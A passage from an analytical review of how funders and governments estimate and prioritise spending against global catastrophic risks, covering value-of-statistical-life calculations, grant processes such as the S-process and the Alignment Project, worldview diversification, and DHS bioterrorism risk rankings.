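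He thinks faster science is too dangerous only if the specialists are right (a 1 in 4 chance), the dangerous discoveries still lie ahead (1 in 2), and science cannot help the world reach safety sooner (1 in 2). Multiplying these gives about 6%. He declines to multiply the 6% by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

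That refusal determines the answer. Suppose the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. A 6% chance of the specialists' extinction risk then gives an expected loss of 0.06 × 0.00023 × 10,000, or about 0.14 years, which is more than four times the gain from a year of science. On these figures, science would do more expected harm than good if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years. A funder can reasonably distrust such a calculation, but someone who accepts expected values can't dismiss the danger only because it is 6% likely.

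### The value of a statistical life

Many governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs.

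In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on a package that includes vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume this would cut the decade's chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

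With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million people. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7% a year, as if it all came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

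They chose cautious values for most of these inputs. Their value for a statistical life was below the US Department of Transportation's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million, their 7% discount rate was higher than many economists would use, and they ignored the lives of foreigners. But they offer little evidence that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which only restates the assumption. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would fail their cautious test.

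Whether a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is modest depends on the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to put the risk at 1.85% for the decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it. The tournament's superforecasters were far less worried, giving a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe that killed over 10% of humanity by 2030 and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The chance of 5 billion deaths must lie between those two figures, so 0.1 points could be a large part of the risk or exceed it.

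For pandemics, they also give an argument that doesn't depend on unprecedented events. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate put Covid-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic part of the package to cost. The programme would still have to remove a fifth of the risk, but the 1% figure is based on past pandemics.

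*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the superforecasters' figures from the tournament (XPT). It estimates what removing one hundredth of each risk would be worth to the US government, valuing each life at $7 million and using a discount rate of 3%.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | $11.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
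| AI | $5.9 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Pathogens | $5.0 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Natural hazards other than disease | $0.1 billion | $0.12 billion |

Nuclear war ranks first if the government counts all catastrophes, but AI ranks first if it counts only extinctions. Part of this reversal is an artefact of the first column, which treats every catastrophe as killing exactly 10% of humanity when some would kill far more. The column's values are therefore too low. It values preventing AI catastrophes less than preventing AI extinction, which can't be right because an extinction is also a catastrophe. Nuclear war's lead over AI might disappear if the deaths were counted fully.

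### Objections to pricing catastrophes

Economists designed the value of a statistical life for small changes in individual risk, such as those from safer roads. People's willingness to pay $700 for a slightly lower risk of death may be a poor guide to the value of preventing the loss of most of a society. Colmer (2020) argues in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life?* that such methods probably understated the benefits of measures against Covid-19, by an amount that was very hard to estimate. If he is right, the usual values may be too low for an even larger disaster.

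Governments don't apply the figure consistently either, which is one of the complaints in *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric*. Health analysts often use a much lower value. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit of their package falls to about $412 billion, which barely covers its cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that the $50,000 threshold is outdated and has no principled basis, and that many parts of the package would pass even at that threshold.

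Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. For example, people who would give up 20% of their income to avert any one of six catastrophes can't give up 120% to avert all six. Each project they pay for leaves them less money for the next.

Published estimates are large enough for this to matter. Martin and Pindyck, in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar figure for AI, even at low estimates of the risk. A government considering a $1,800 billion food stockpile therefore has to account for the problem, though a foundation making a $1 million grant can ignore it.

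Some economists would keep cost-benefit analysis despite these weaknesses. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a government minister accepted that it suits small changes and familiar risks, but argued that abandoning it would leave governments without a disciplined way to account for human extinction. This is a fair argument for doing the calculation, but it doesn't make the result more certain.

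### How much would research reduce the risk?

All these methods require someone to judge how much an action would reduce the risk. Barrett assumed that his two measures could remove between 10% and 90% of it, and Shulman and Thornley assumed a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Clancy used a figure from medicine to consider whether better science could make the time of perils safer. A year of science lengthens lives by about 0.26%, so he assumed that it would reduce the new danger by the same proportion. He found that a year of science would have to reduce the annual extinction risk by about 2% to make up for making the danger arrive sooner. Nobody has measured whether research on engineered pandemics reduces the risk by more or less than that.

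The calculations also assume that the decision-maker will follow the research, without which even perfect information has no value. In the mask example, if there were a 10% chance that the government would follow the study and a 90% chance that it would buy the masks regardless, the study would be worth $7 million instead of $70 million. Shulman and Thornley point out that politicians have little incentive to push for measures against catastrophes.

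A funder can instead ask how much a project would have to achieve to justify its cost. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, a $1 million grant would pay for itself if it cut the decade's chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 650 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and almost any project with a plausible story would seem to meet the requirement. The calculation may therefore persuade a government to spend more on research, but it does little to help a funder choose between proposals. A reader of the post on tournament forecasts wrote that they had never seen such a calculation used to justify an actual existential-risk grant.

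## How do funders combine reviewers' judgements with hazard estimates?

Funders mostly don't combine the two in a calculation. None of the funders below publishes a procedure for multiplying a peer-review score by a modelled hazard, even though a project's value depends on both. Some choose a hazard first, then ask reviewers to pick projects that address it. Others ask each reviewer for numbers that already take everything into account, and use a formula to divide the money. At Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, programme staff investigate grants and recommend them to a colleague.

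### Choosing the hazard first

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first compared whole fields on three criteria: importance (how likely and how harmful a problem is), neglectedness (how little other funders spend on it) and tractability (how much progress extra money could bring). In March 2015 it published a ranking of possible global catastrophes in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest priority. The table lists ten of the fields, with the staff's informal view of each.

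| Field | Tier | Risk | Openings for a donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong |
| Advanced AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
| Food security | 3 | Medium, highly uncertain | Highly uncertain |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many |
| Climate change | 4 | Medium-high | Not many |
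| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Not many |
| Asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong |

Nuclear weapons ranked below geomagnetic storms, which are solar disturbances that can black out power grids. Staff thought nuclear weapons were the bigger risk but saw few good openings left for a donor. Antibiotic resistance came last, despite offering plenty of useful work, because staff thought it unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Work on volcanoes had very little funding, but staff had heard few ideas for reducing the danger beyond research and better prediction. AI was hard to rank because a major donor had just entered the field, and staff didn't know how much room he had left for other donors.

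Staff used hardly any hazard modelling to produce the ranking. They called the worst AI scenario, an extremely powerful system with the wrong values, "highly uncertain but plausible" over the next century. The few numerical estimates were lower bounds, such as a more than 50% chance of a major natural pandemic and a more than 20% chance of an eruption that cools the atmosphere. Labels such as "high" and "medium-high" are enough to sort fields into tiers, but not to determine whether one field should get twice or fifty times as much money as another. In 2025 the organisation gave more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity, which had been the only field in the top tier ten years earlier.

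A ranking like this also depends on which catastrophes count. Open Philanthropy chose not to limit its funding to work against extinction. Some people who care mainly about the distant future would, because they expect humanity to recover from anything less. Beckstead (2015) explained Open Philanthropy's choice in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*. Disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people seem much more likely than extinction, and civilisation might never fully recover from one. As an invented example, if a pandemic on that scale were 100 times as likely as one that killed everyone, and civilisation had a 1% chance of never recovering from the smaller one, the two would threaten the long-term future equally.

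The weak point in this argument is the chance of no recovery, which Beckstead calls highly uncertain and does not quantify. History provides little evidence, since neither the world wars nor the 1918 influenza killed more than about 5% of humanity. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before the rapid scientific progress that he fears a catastrophe could end. He also allows that AI may be an exception, because it might be nearly as likely to cause extinction as a lesser disaster. He wrote that he and his colleagues might substantially change their approach if they changed their minds about recovery. A funder who was sure of recovery would have little reason to study geomagnetic storms, for example, because they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

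#### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had settled on its hazard before it invited any proposals. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria:

- relevance to the project's aims
- feasibility within the time and budget
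- innovation beyond small improvements on existing work
- actionability, meaning results that developers or policymakers could use
- a team and resources likely to deliver

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass all five criteria, so a highly original plan couldn't make up for a weak team. The feasibility and team criteria bear on a project's chance of success. Actionability is close to the chance that its results will be used, which few review forms cover so directly. None of the criteria covers how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much harm it would do, or what share of the risk the research could remove.

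The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, and 60 received funding. The institute's "research sponsors" judged the short first-stage applications, then spent three or four weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The sponsors stayed off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for projects they had helped shape.

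This rule protected a fairly small part of the decision. The first stage had already eliminated about seven in eight applications, and the expert reviewers and moderation board rejected about two in five of the rest. Reviewers are quite good at spotting weak proposals, but a sponsor who rejects seven in eight probably has to reject some good ones too, with only a short form to judge them by. In an earlier programme, the UK AI Security Institute left the first cut to more than 150 external reviewers, who shortlisted 82 of over 300 applications. An expert panel assessed those, and the institute then chose 20.

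The Alignment Project began with about £15 million and had over £27 million available by February 2026. The UK government announced the first grants that month in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute later said in a notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

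OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also joined the coalition. These companies build or sell the kind of systems the research is meant to make safer. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection. However, the published rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria, and the institute hasn't said which funders did so.

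The Future of Life Institute used a similar arrangement in 2015 for an AI safety research competition with money from Elon Musk. An expert panel reviewed the proposals, and 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications shared about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of this after concluding that there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The panel's work therefore influenced how much money the field received as well as which projects were funded.

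#### What a fixed field leaves out

Picking the hazard first gives much the same result as multiplying when hazards differ by factors of thousands, as in the example of proposals A and B. It works less well once each field has its own budget. Suppose a funder thinks that a successful AI project is worth ten times as much as a successful volcano project. The weakest AI project it funds has a 5% chance of success, and the best volcano project it rejects has a 60% chance. Multiplying value by chance of success gives 50 for the AI project (10 × 5) and 60 for the volcano project (1 × 60). The funder should move the money to the volcano project, but nobody notices because separate panels reviewed the two projects.

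### Combining reviewers' numbers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes projects on different hazards compete for the same money. It advises Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, on which grants to make, and has helped him direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and its evaluators "recommenders".

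Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant to show how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The curves fall because an applicant spends its first dollars on its best ideas. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money. The recommenders meet to discuss their disagreements and can revise their curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in the fund's process four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the software then has the recommenders take turns, each giving a little to the applicant for which they think the next dollar would do the most good.

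In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have $300,000 to give, in steps of $100,000. (In the fund's 2021 round, the software moved $1,000 at a time.) The table shows the value they put on the next dollar.

| Recommender and project | Project has nothing | Has $100,000 | Has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: laboratory audits | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana: emergency food | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana: AI monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
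| Ben: laboratory audits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: emergency food | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben: AI monitoring | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Ana goes first and funds the audits, and then Ben funds AI monitoring. They make the same choices on their second turns, because Ana still values the audits at 8 and Ben still values AI monitoring at 6. The audits now have $200,000, so Ana values another dollar there at 6 and gives her last $100,000 to food, which she values at 7. Ben now values AI monitoring at 3 and food at 4, even after Ana's contribution, so he gives to food as well. Each project ends up with $200,000.

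Ben's enthusiasm was enough for AI monitoring to do well, even though Ana thought it was worthless. If the software had averaged their curves and divided the $600,000 accordingly, food would have received $300,000, the audits $200,000 and AI monitoring $100,000. The difference is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Two recommenders publicly objected to a $119,000 grant for the Charter Cities Institute that year, but the grant stayed on the list.

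Since 2024 the fund has added a simulated recommender that uses the average of all the recommenders' curves. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The simulated recommender and the real ones favoured different applicants. FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it, and $1.56 million of the institute's $1.61 million came from one group of three recommenders.

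Wang's study of rejected conference papers gives some reason to doubt that lone supporters should have this much influence, since their favourites did no better than papers picked at random. But the comparison is loose, because the fund's recommenders hear each other's objections and backing one applicant leaves them less money for others, which may make them more careful than conference reviewers.

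#### What the curves hide

A recommender's curve has to reflect the probability and harm of a catastrophe as well as the applicant's chance of reducing it. The fund publishes only the resulting amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether two recommenders disagreed about the hazard or about the applicant. Better evidence about the hazard could change the mind of a recommender who gives AI monitoring a zero because she thinks AI is safe, but not of one who thinks the team is incompetent. If recommenders estimated the hazard separately from the applicant's chance of reducing it, the fund could replace a guess about the hazard with a better one, such as the median of a forecasting group, without repeating the whole review.

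The numbers may also be based on very little investigation. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz writes that he spent far more than the required hours on both the 2024 and 2025 rounds but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. This made the recommenders' job harder, because they had to rank good projects against each other instead of only deciding whether each was good enough. Studies of peer review find that reviewers agree least when ranking good projects.

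Applicants can benefit from asking for more than they need. In 2021 the software's default curve for the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line to zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the fund stops giving when the next dollar is worth 5. An applicant that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it convinces a recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, although its best work hasn't changed. Recommenders who notice the problem can correct for it by drawing a different curve.

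The grants depend as much on Tallinn's view of the recommenders as on their view of the applicants. In 2025 the fund ran a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, for fairness and freedom, with three each. The fund expected the freedom recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million in total, but they directed $13.99 million. That was about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each main-track recommender. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts himself.

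Drawing curves lets funders see where more money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. SecureBio, which works on pandemics, would have received $780,000 (about 16%) of the extra $5 million, more than any other organisation on the list. Biosecurity as a whole received only about 7% of the actual round. A donor who looked only at the actual grants might have concluded that the recommenders saw little more to do in biosecurity.

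Other funders have adopted the method or use simpler ones. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, lets several funders share the S-process and choose whose evaluations to follow. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators earn 2% of the money distributed through their evaluations, so they gain nothing by advising a funder to wait. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, has its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and funds those whose average passes a threshold. This is closer to ordinary peer review, except that the managers judge the whole value of the grant, including the importance of the hazard.

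### Leaving the decision to staff

Staff at Coefficient Giving may consult outside experts before they seek a colleague's approval, but they don't have to follow an average score. After the organisation's leaders choose a field, staff also narrow it to specific topics before inviting proposals. In February 2025, for example, the organisation asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

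Open Philanthropy has at times tried to estimate how much each dollar it spends should reduce risk. In a 2021 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, gave a rough estimate of $200 trillion per "world saved" for the last dollar the organisation would spend on the long-term future. At that rate, a $1 million grant would have to cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 200 million. The figure could help a funder decide whether to spend now or wait for better opportunities, but it can't help an officer choose between two grants, because nobody can tell whether a project reduces the risk by 1 in 200 million or 1 in 2 billion.

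Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended staff discretion in 2016 as part of what he called "hits-based giving". He expected a few very successful grants to account for most of the good a funder does, and thought that requiring strong evidence or wide agreement would exclude many of them. An officer who has spent months on a subject may see possibilities that a panel would miss. Staff can also act quickly and keep dangerous details of a biology project among two or three people. The research on ARPA-E that Wang cites offers some support for giving staff this discretion.

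However, an officer's errors are not offset by other people's judgements, as they would be in a panel's average. Officers investigate for longer than reviewers, so they may well be more reliable than a single reviewer, but Coefficient Giving publishes no scores to check this against. A colleague's second signature gives little protection if the colleague knows the project mainly through the investigating officer's account. Officers also tend to work in the field they fund and know many of the applicants, and an applicant who disagrees with the main funder's officer may have few other sources of funding. These problems grow with a funder's budget, and Coefficient Giving's budget has grown fast.

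The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on individuals, though at an earlier stage. An applicant must first win a "speculation grant" to be sure of a place in a round. These grants are awarded by a group of trusted people, each chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so applicants who don't get one rarely reach the recommenders. Those who do can receive money within about a month, while a full round takes six to eight months. This speed helps urgent work, and a mistaken grant carries less risk because most of the grants are small.

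### Splitting money between worldviews

A funder that followed only expected values might give all its money to research on catastrophes, even if it thought the view behind this choice was probably wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the distant future matters enormously, and a 90% chance that only people alive today count. If the distant future matters, a dollar of research does 1,000 units of good and a dollar of health care does 1. If only people alive today count, research does 1 unit and health care does 10. The expected value of a dollar of research is (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 1), or about 101 units. For health care it is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 10), or about 9.

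Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted what Karnofsky called "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and the funder gives substantial money to the causes favoured by each worldview it finds plausible. This is partly why much of its money still goes to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

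Diminishing returns are a good reason to split the money, since the tenth grant in a small field is usually worth less than the first. A funder can also doubt that the 1,000 units and the 10 units measure the same thing, because only one of the worldviews counts possible future people. Splitting the money limits the damage if one worldview is mistaken. Staff who work on several causes also learn things that a funder with a single cause would miss.

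The weakness of this approach is that it provides no rule for how large each share should be. In the example, a funder could defend a 10-to-90 split that matches its beliefs, an equal split, or some other division. Once a share exists, its officers no longer have to show that their last grant is better than the best one another cause rejected. A funder who trusted the 1,000-unit figure would also be giving up a lot of expected good by splitting the money. Splitting money between worldviews also doesn't protect against errors shared within one of them. If everyone who allocates the AI money has the same mistaken picture of how a disaster would happen, the health grants won't correct it.

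The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks apply the same idea on a smaller scale, but they didn't keep the money separate. In 2025 the freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone. The fund acknowledged that recommenders had crossed between tracks so often that the tracks meant less. For 2026 it planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and recommenders who consider only that round's applications. This better protects each subject's share, but recommenders can't move money to a better project elsewhere.

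### Did the grants work?

Funders have published few systematic evaluations of their past grants to reduce catastrophic risks. The best-known evaluation of such grants is by Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, who in 2021 reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged about half to have been at least as successful as expected and found very little information about roughly a quarter.

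These results are hard to interpret. A success rate of half might be high for a fund aiming for rare, large successes but low for one paying for routine work. Sempere could judge what the grantees produced, but not whether the risk of a catastrophe had fallen. He also had no comparison with rejected applicants, some of whom might have done just as well with the money.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays grantees monthly, after they report on their milestones, and its staff review a final report to see whether each funded project met its agreed outcomes. These checks should catch teams that fail to deliver, but a team could meet every milestone and still produce results that no AI company ever uses.

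The S-process could support a better test because its recommenders write down what they expect before the money is spent. The fund lets them publish their own curves, and its simulations of larger budgets identify organisations that narrowly missed getting more. A researcher could follow these organisations alongside the others for several years and see whether those that recommenders valued more highly achieved more. The fund would still need a measure of achievement other than growth or later fundraising, since its own grants contribute to both.

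## What happened when public bodies ranked biological threats to guide research?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to calculate which hazards its research should address, an approach that private funders have mostly avoided. In 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, a presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, partly to guide research spending. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) dates the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to January 2006.

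In 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO) instead began asking experts to choose the diseases most in need of research. DHS was concerned with deliberate attacks on the United States and WHO with epidemics anywhere, so a difference between their lists is not evidence that either was wrong. But both bodies had to decide what to do about pathogens that did not exist yet.

### A ranking from a model

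DHS asked for an independent review of its assessment. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes how the ranking worked. The contractor, Battelle, built an event tree with 17 stages, from a terrorist group's first decision to the public health response. Experts gave a probability for each branch and a range to show their uncertainty. For each of 28 agents (pathogens and toxins), a computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges. Other models simulated how many people each attack would kill. Each agent's risk was the sum of probability times deaths across all its scenarios.

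Most of the terms in this sum were tiny. Given that terrorists had used a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 20,000, it would add two millionths of a death to the expected death toll. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios.

The model still relied heavily on opinion. According to the National Research Council, the experts' estimates implied a probability of about 80% that terrorists would choose one of three agents out of the 28, and most of the experts worked for Battelle. The reviewers wanted DHS to show these estimates next to the results, so that readers could see how much an agent's rank depended on a guess about terrorists' preferences. Other departments had little chance to correct such guesses early. *National Preparedness* (2011), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that DHS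 asked health officials to comment only after it had drafted the assessment.

DHS also produced rankings for particular purposes. One was meant to identify discoveries that would greatly change the estimated risk. Another, for research on vaccines and drugs, took into account how many deaths each agent might cause and how well existing treatments worked. It left out the chance that the research would succeed, because it did not include how close researchers were to a better treatment.

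### Terrorists and earthquakes

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, all of whom had served on the review committee, complain that the event tree treated terrorists like a natural hazard such as an earthquake. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists may notice a new defence and look for a weakness elsewhere. The event tree gave their choices fixed probabilities, so the chance of terrorists choosing an agent would have stayed the same even if researchers had discovered that it was far deadlier than anyone thought.

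This can reverse a ranking of research projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists can use agent P, which would kill 1,000 people, or agent Q, which would kill 600. Experts estimate an 80% chance that the terrorists would choose P and a 20% chance that they would choose Q. A funder can pay for a vaccine that cuts deaths from P to 100, or for a hospital treatment that halves deaths from either agent.

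| Project | Expected deaths if terrorists keep to the experts' probabilities | Deaths if terrorists use the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 920 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against P | 200 | 600 |
| Treatment for both | 460 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks much better than the treatment, but if terrorists see the vaccine and switch to Q, the treatment saves more lives.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that the DHS method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given low probabilities to that target and that weapon. This argument is less convincing, because any one detailed scenario is unlikely and an event tree allows for that by adding up all the scenarios. The method's fixed probabilities are a more serious fault.

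The National Research Council proposed three alternatives. The first was a decision tree in which terrorists choose whatever they expect to do the most damage. The second was an optimisation model in which the government invests in defences, terrorists respond to what they see, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The third was a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. The reviewers admitted that the game-theory model could not yet choose a whole portfolio of defences, and that nobody knew how long it would take to run on a realistic problem. They also recommended exercises in which people play the part of terrorists. These exercises are a fairly cheap way to find overlooked weaknesses, but they don't show which defence is worth buying.

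In a rebuttal of a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that the alternatives assume terrorists know which choices would kill the most people. It said that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need to represent what terrorists believe, and DHS had even less information about that. DHS also said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities.

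The National Research Council accepted that its optimisation model was very cautious, and pointed out that fewer people would die than predicted if terrorists wanted something other than the most deaths. That is true, but the caution can still misdirect research money. In the example, if terrorists never hear about the vaccine and keep to the experts' probabilities, funding the treatment would lead to 460 expected deaths, compared with 200 for the vaccine. Nobody knows how well informed terrorists are, so a funder would want to see both columns of the table.

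DHS also had two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, consult seven specialists about the method, and it published the result. Five agreed that event trees and related techniques were useful for terrorism, and two had reservations about using them alone. The seven were not necessarily familiar with the assessment itself, so the poll is some evidence for the general approach but almost none for how DHS had applied it. Ezell, Bennett (who had managed the assessment) and colleagues later answered the critics in a journal article, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). The paper also introduced game theory as a tool that might help with adversaries who adapt.

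### The other criticisms

The reviewers found a mistake in how DHS accounted for repeated attacks. Suppose a terrorist group has succeeded once, each further attack has a 90% chance of success, and the group stops at its first failure. The expected number of successes is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the correction proposed by DHS's contractor gave 91. DHS acknowledged the error but said it had no effect on the ranking, because the published figures were shares of the total risk. Dividing by the total does remove any factor that is the same for every agent.

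The reviewers also objected to the use of shares. If a national alarm system cut deaths from all 28 agents by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. DHS replied that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risks and that it could restore the original scale at the "push of a button". Shares may be enough for choosing between two pathogens, but a government needs the original scale to decide whether research on either is worth its cost, or whether the money would do more good in another field such as asteroid tracking.

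Ranking biological agents can also hide good projects. A cheap measure might work against several infectious diseases, none of them near the top of the list. The National Research Council noted that the 2006 ranking would not reveal such a measure, and recommended looking for the set of investments that reduces risk the most for a given budget.

DHS had a better case over its epidemic models. The committee thought these were too detailed because they needed medical data that nobody had for any of the pathogens. DHS replied that the committee had examined a model proposed for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used this kind of model for only six contagious agents. The committee's own account supports DHS on this point, because it lists the detailed model among the plans for 2008. The warning about missing data still applied to those plans.

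The committee and DHS also disagreed about whether to keep the ranges that experts gave for their probabilities. The committee showed that replacing each range with its average would leave the expected number of deaths unchanged, and advised DHS to simplify the model. DHS wanted to keep the ranges so that leaders could see how uncertain the ranking was. For research funding, DHS was probably right, because a single figure doesn't show where better information could change the estimate.

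The National Research Council concluded that nobody should use the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed the faults in it. DHS replied that the Council's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that a simpler exercise, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80% of the ranking. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking was an artefact of the event tree, but if the two exercises drew on the same experts, they could share mistakes.

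### Did DHS's research follow the ranking?

DHS issued further full assessments in 2008, 2010 and 2017. Parnell and colleagues thought the 2008 changes would not have altered their committee's findings. The 2017 version changed more, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2017). It covered 37 agents, included models of how terrorists make some of their choices, and recorded whether each expert was relying on official reports or personal opinion. Only 15 experts took part. DHS officials said they had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations, all except the advice to drop the ranges. GAO did not check whether the changes solved the problems.

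The assessments clearly guided research at one DHS laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland. Officials looked for pathogen data that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated harm. They used the 2010 assessment to identify 22 priority gaps in knowledge, to be closed within 6 to 10 years. The laboratory had about $8 million for this work in 2016. By 2017 its studies had changed 62 figures for eight biological hazards in the risk models.

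This method, unlike a value-of-information calculation, favours studies that would make the risk estimate more accurate even if they would not change a decision. Officials also often made little direct use of the assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) examined 12 DHS plans for responding to attacks with such weapons. The department's risk assessments had directly informed two of the plans, and the officials responsible for two others did not know that the assessments existed.

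By then DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments. GAO recommended written rules on when to use them, and DHS agreed, but by 2016 it had put the work on hold indefinitely. Officials were instead starting to estimate how much of the terrorism risk each of 102 DHS programmes could remove. A research funder needs a similar estimate, which the original ranking lacked.

The 2006 assessment almost entirely left out pathogens that did not exist yet. Parnell and colleagues report that 27 of the 28 agents were natural and that the only engineered one was drug-resistant anthrax. Because the model could rank only the agents on its list, it in effect gave every other pathogen a risk of zero. The committee suggested a quick screening method to decide whether a new or suspected agent needed a full study, and DHS later said it had developed tools for changing threats. The laboratory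 also kept a reserve for surprises, which in 2016 was about $292,000, or less than 4% of its budget for studying threats.

### WHO's list of diseases

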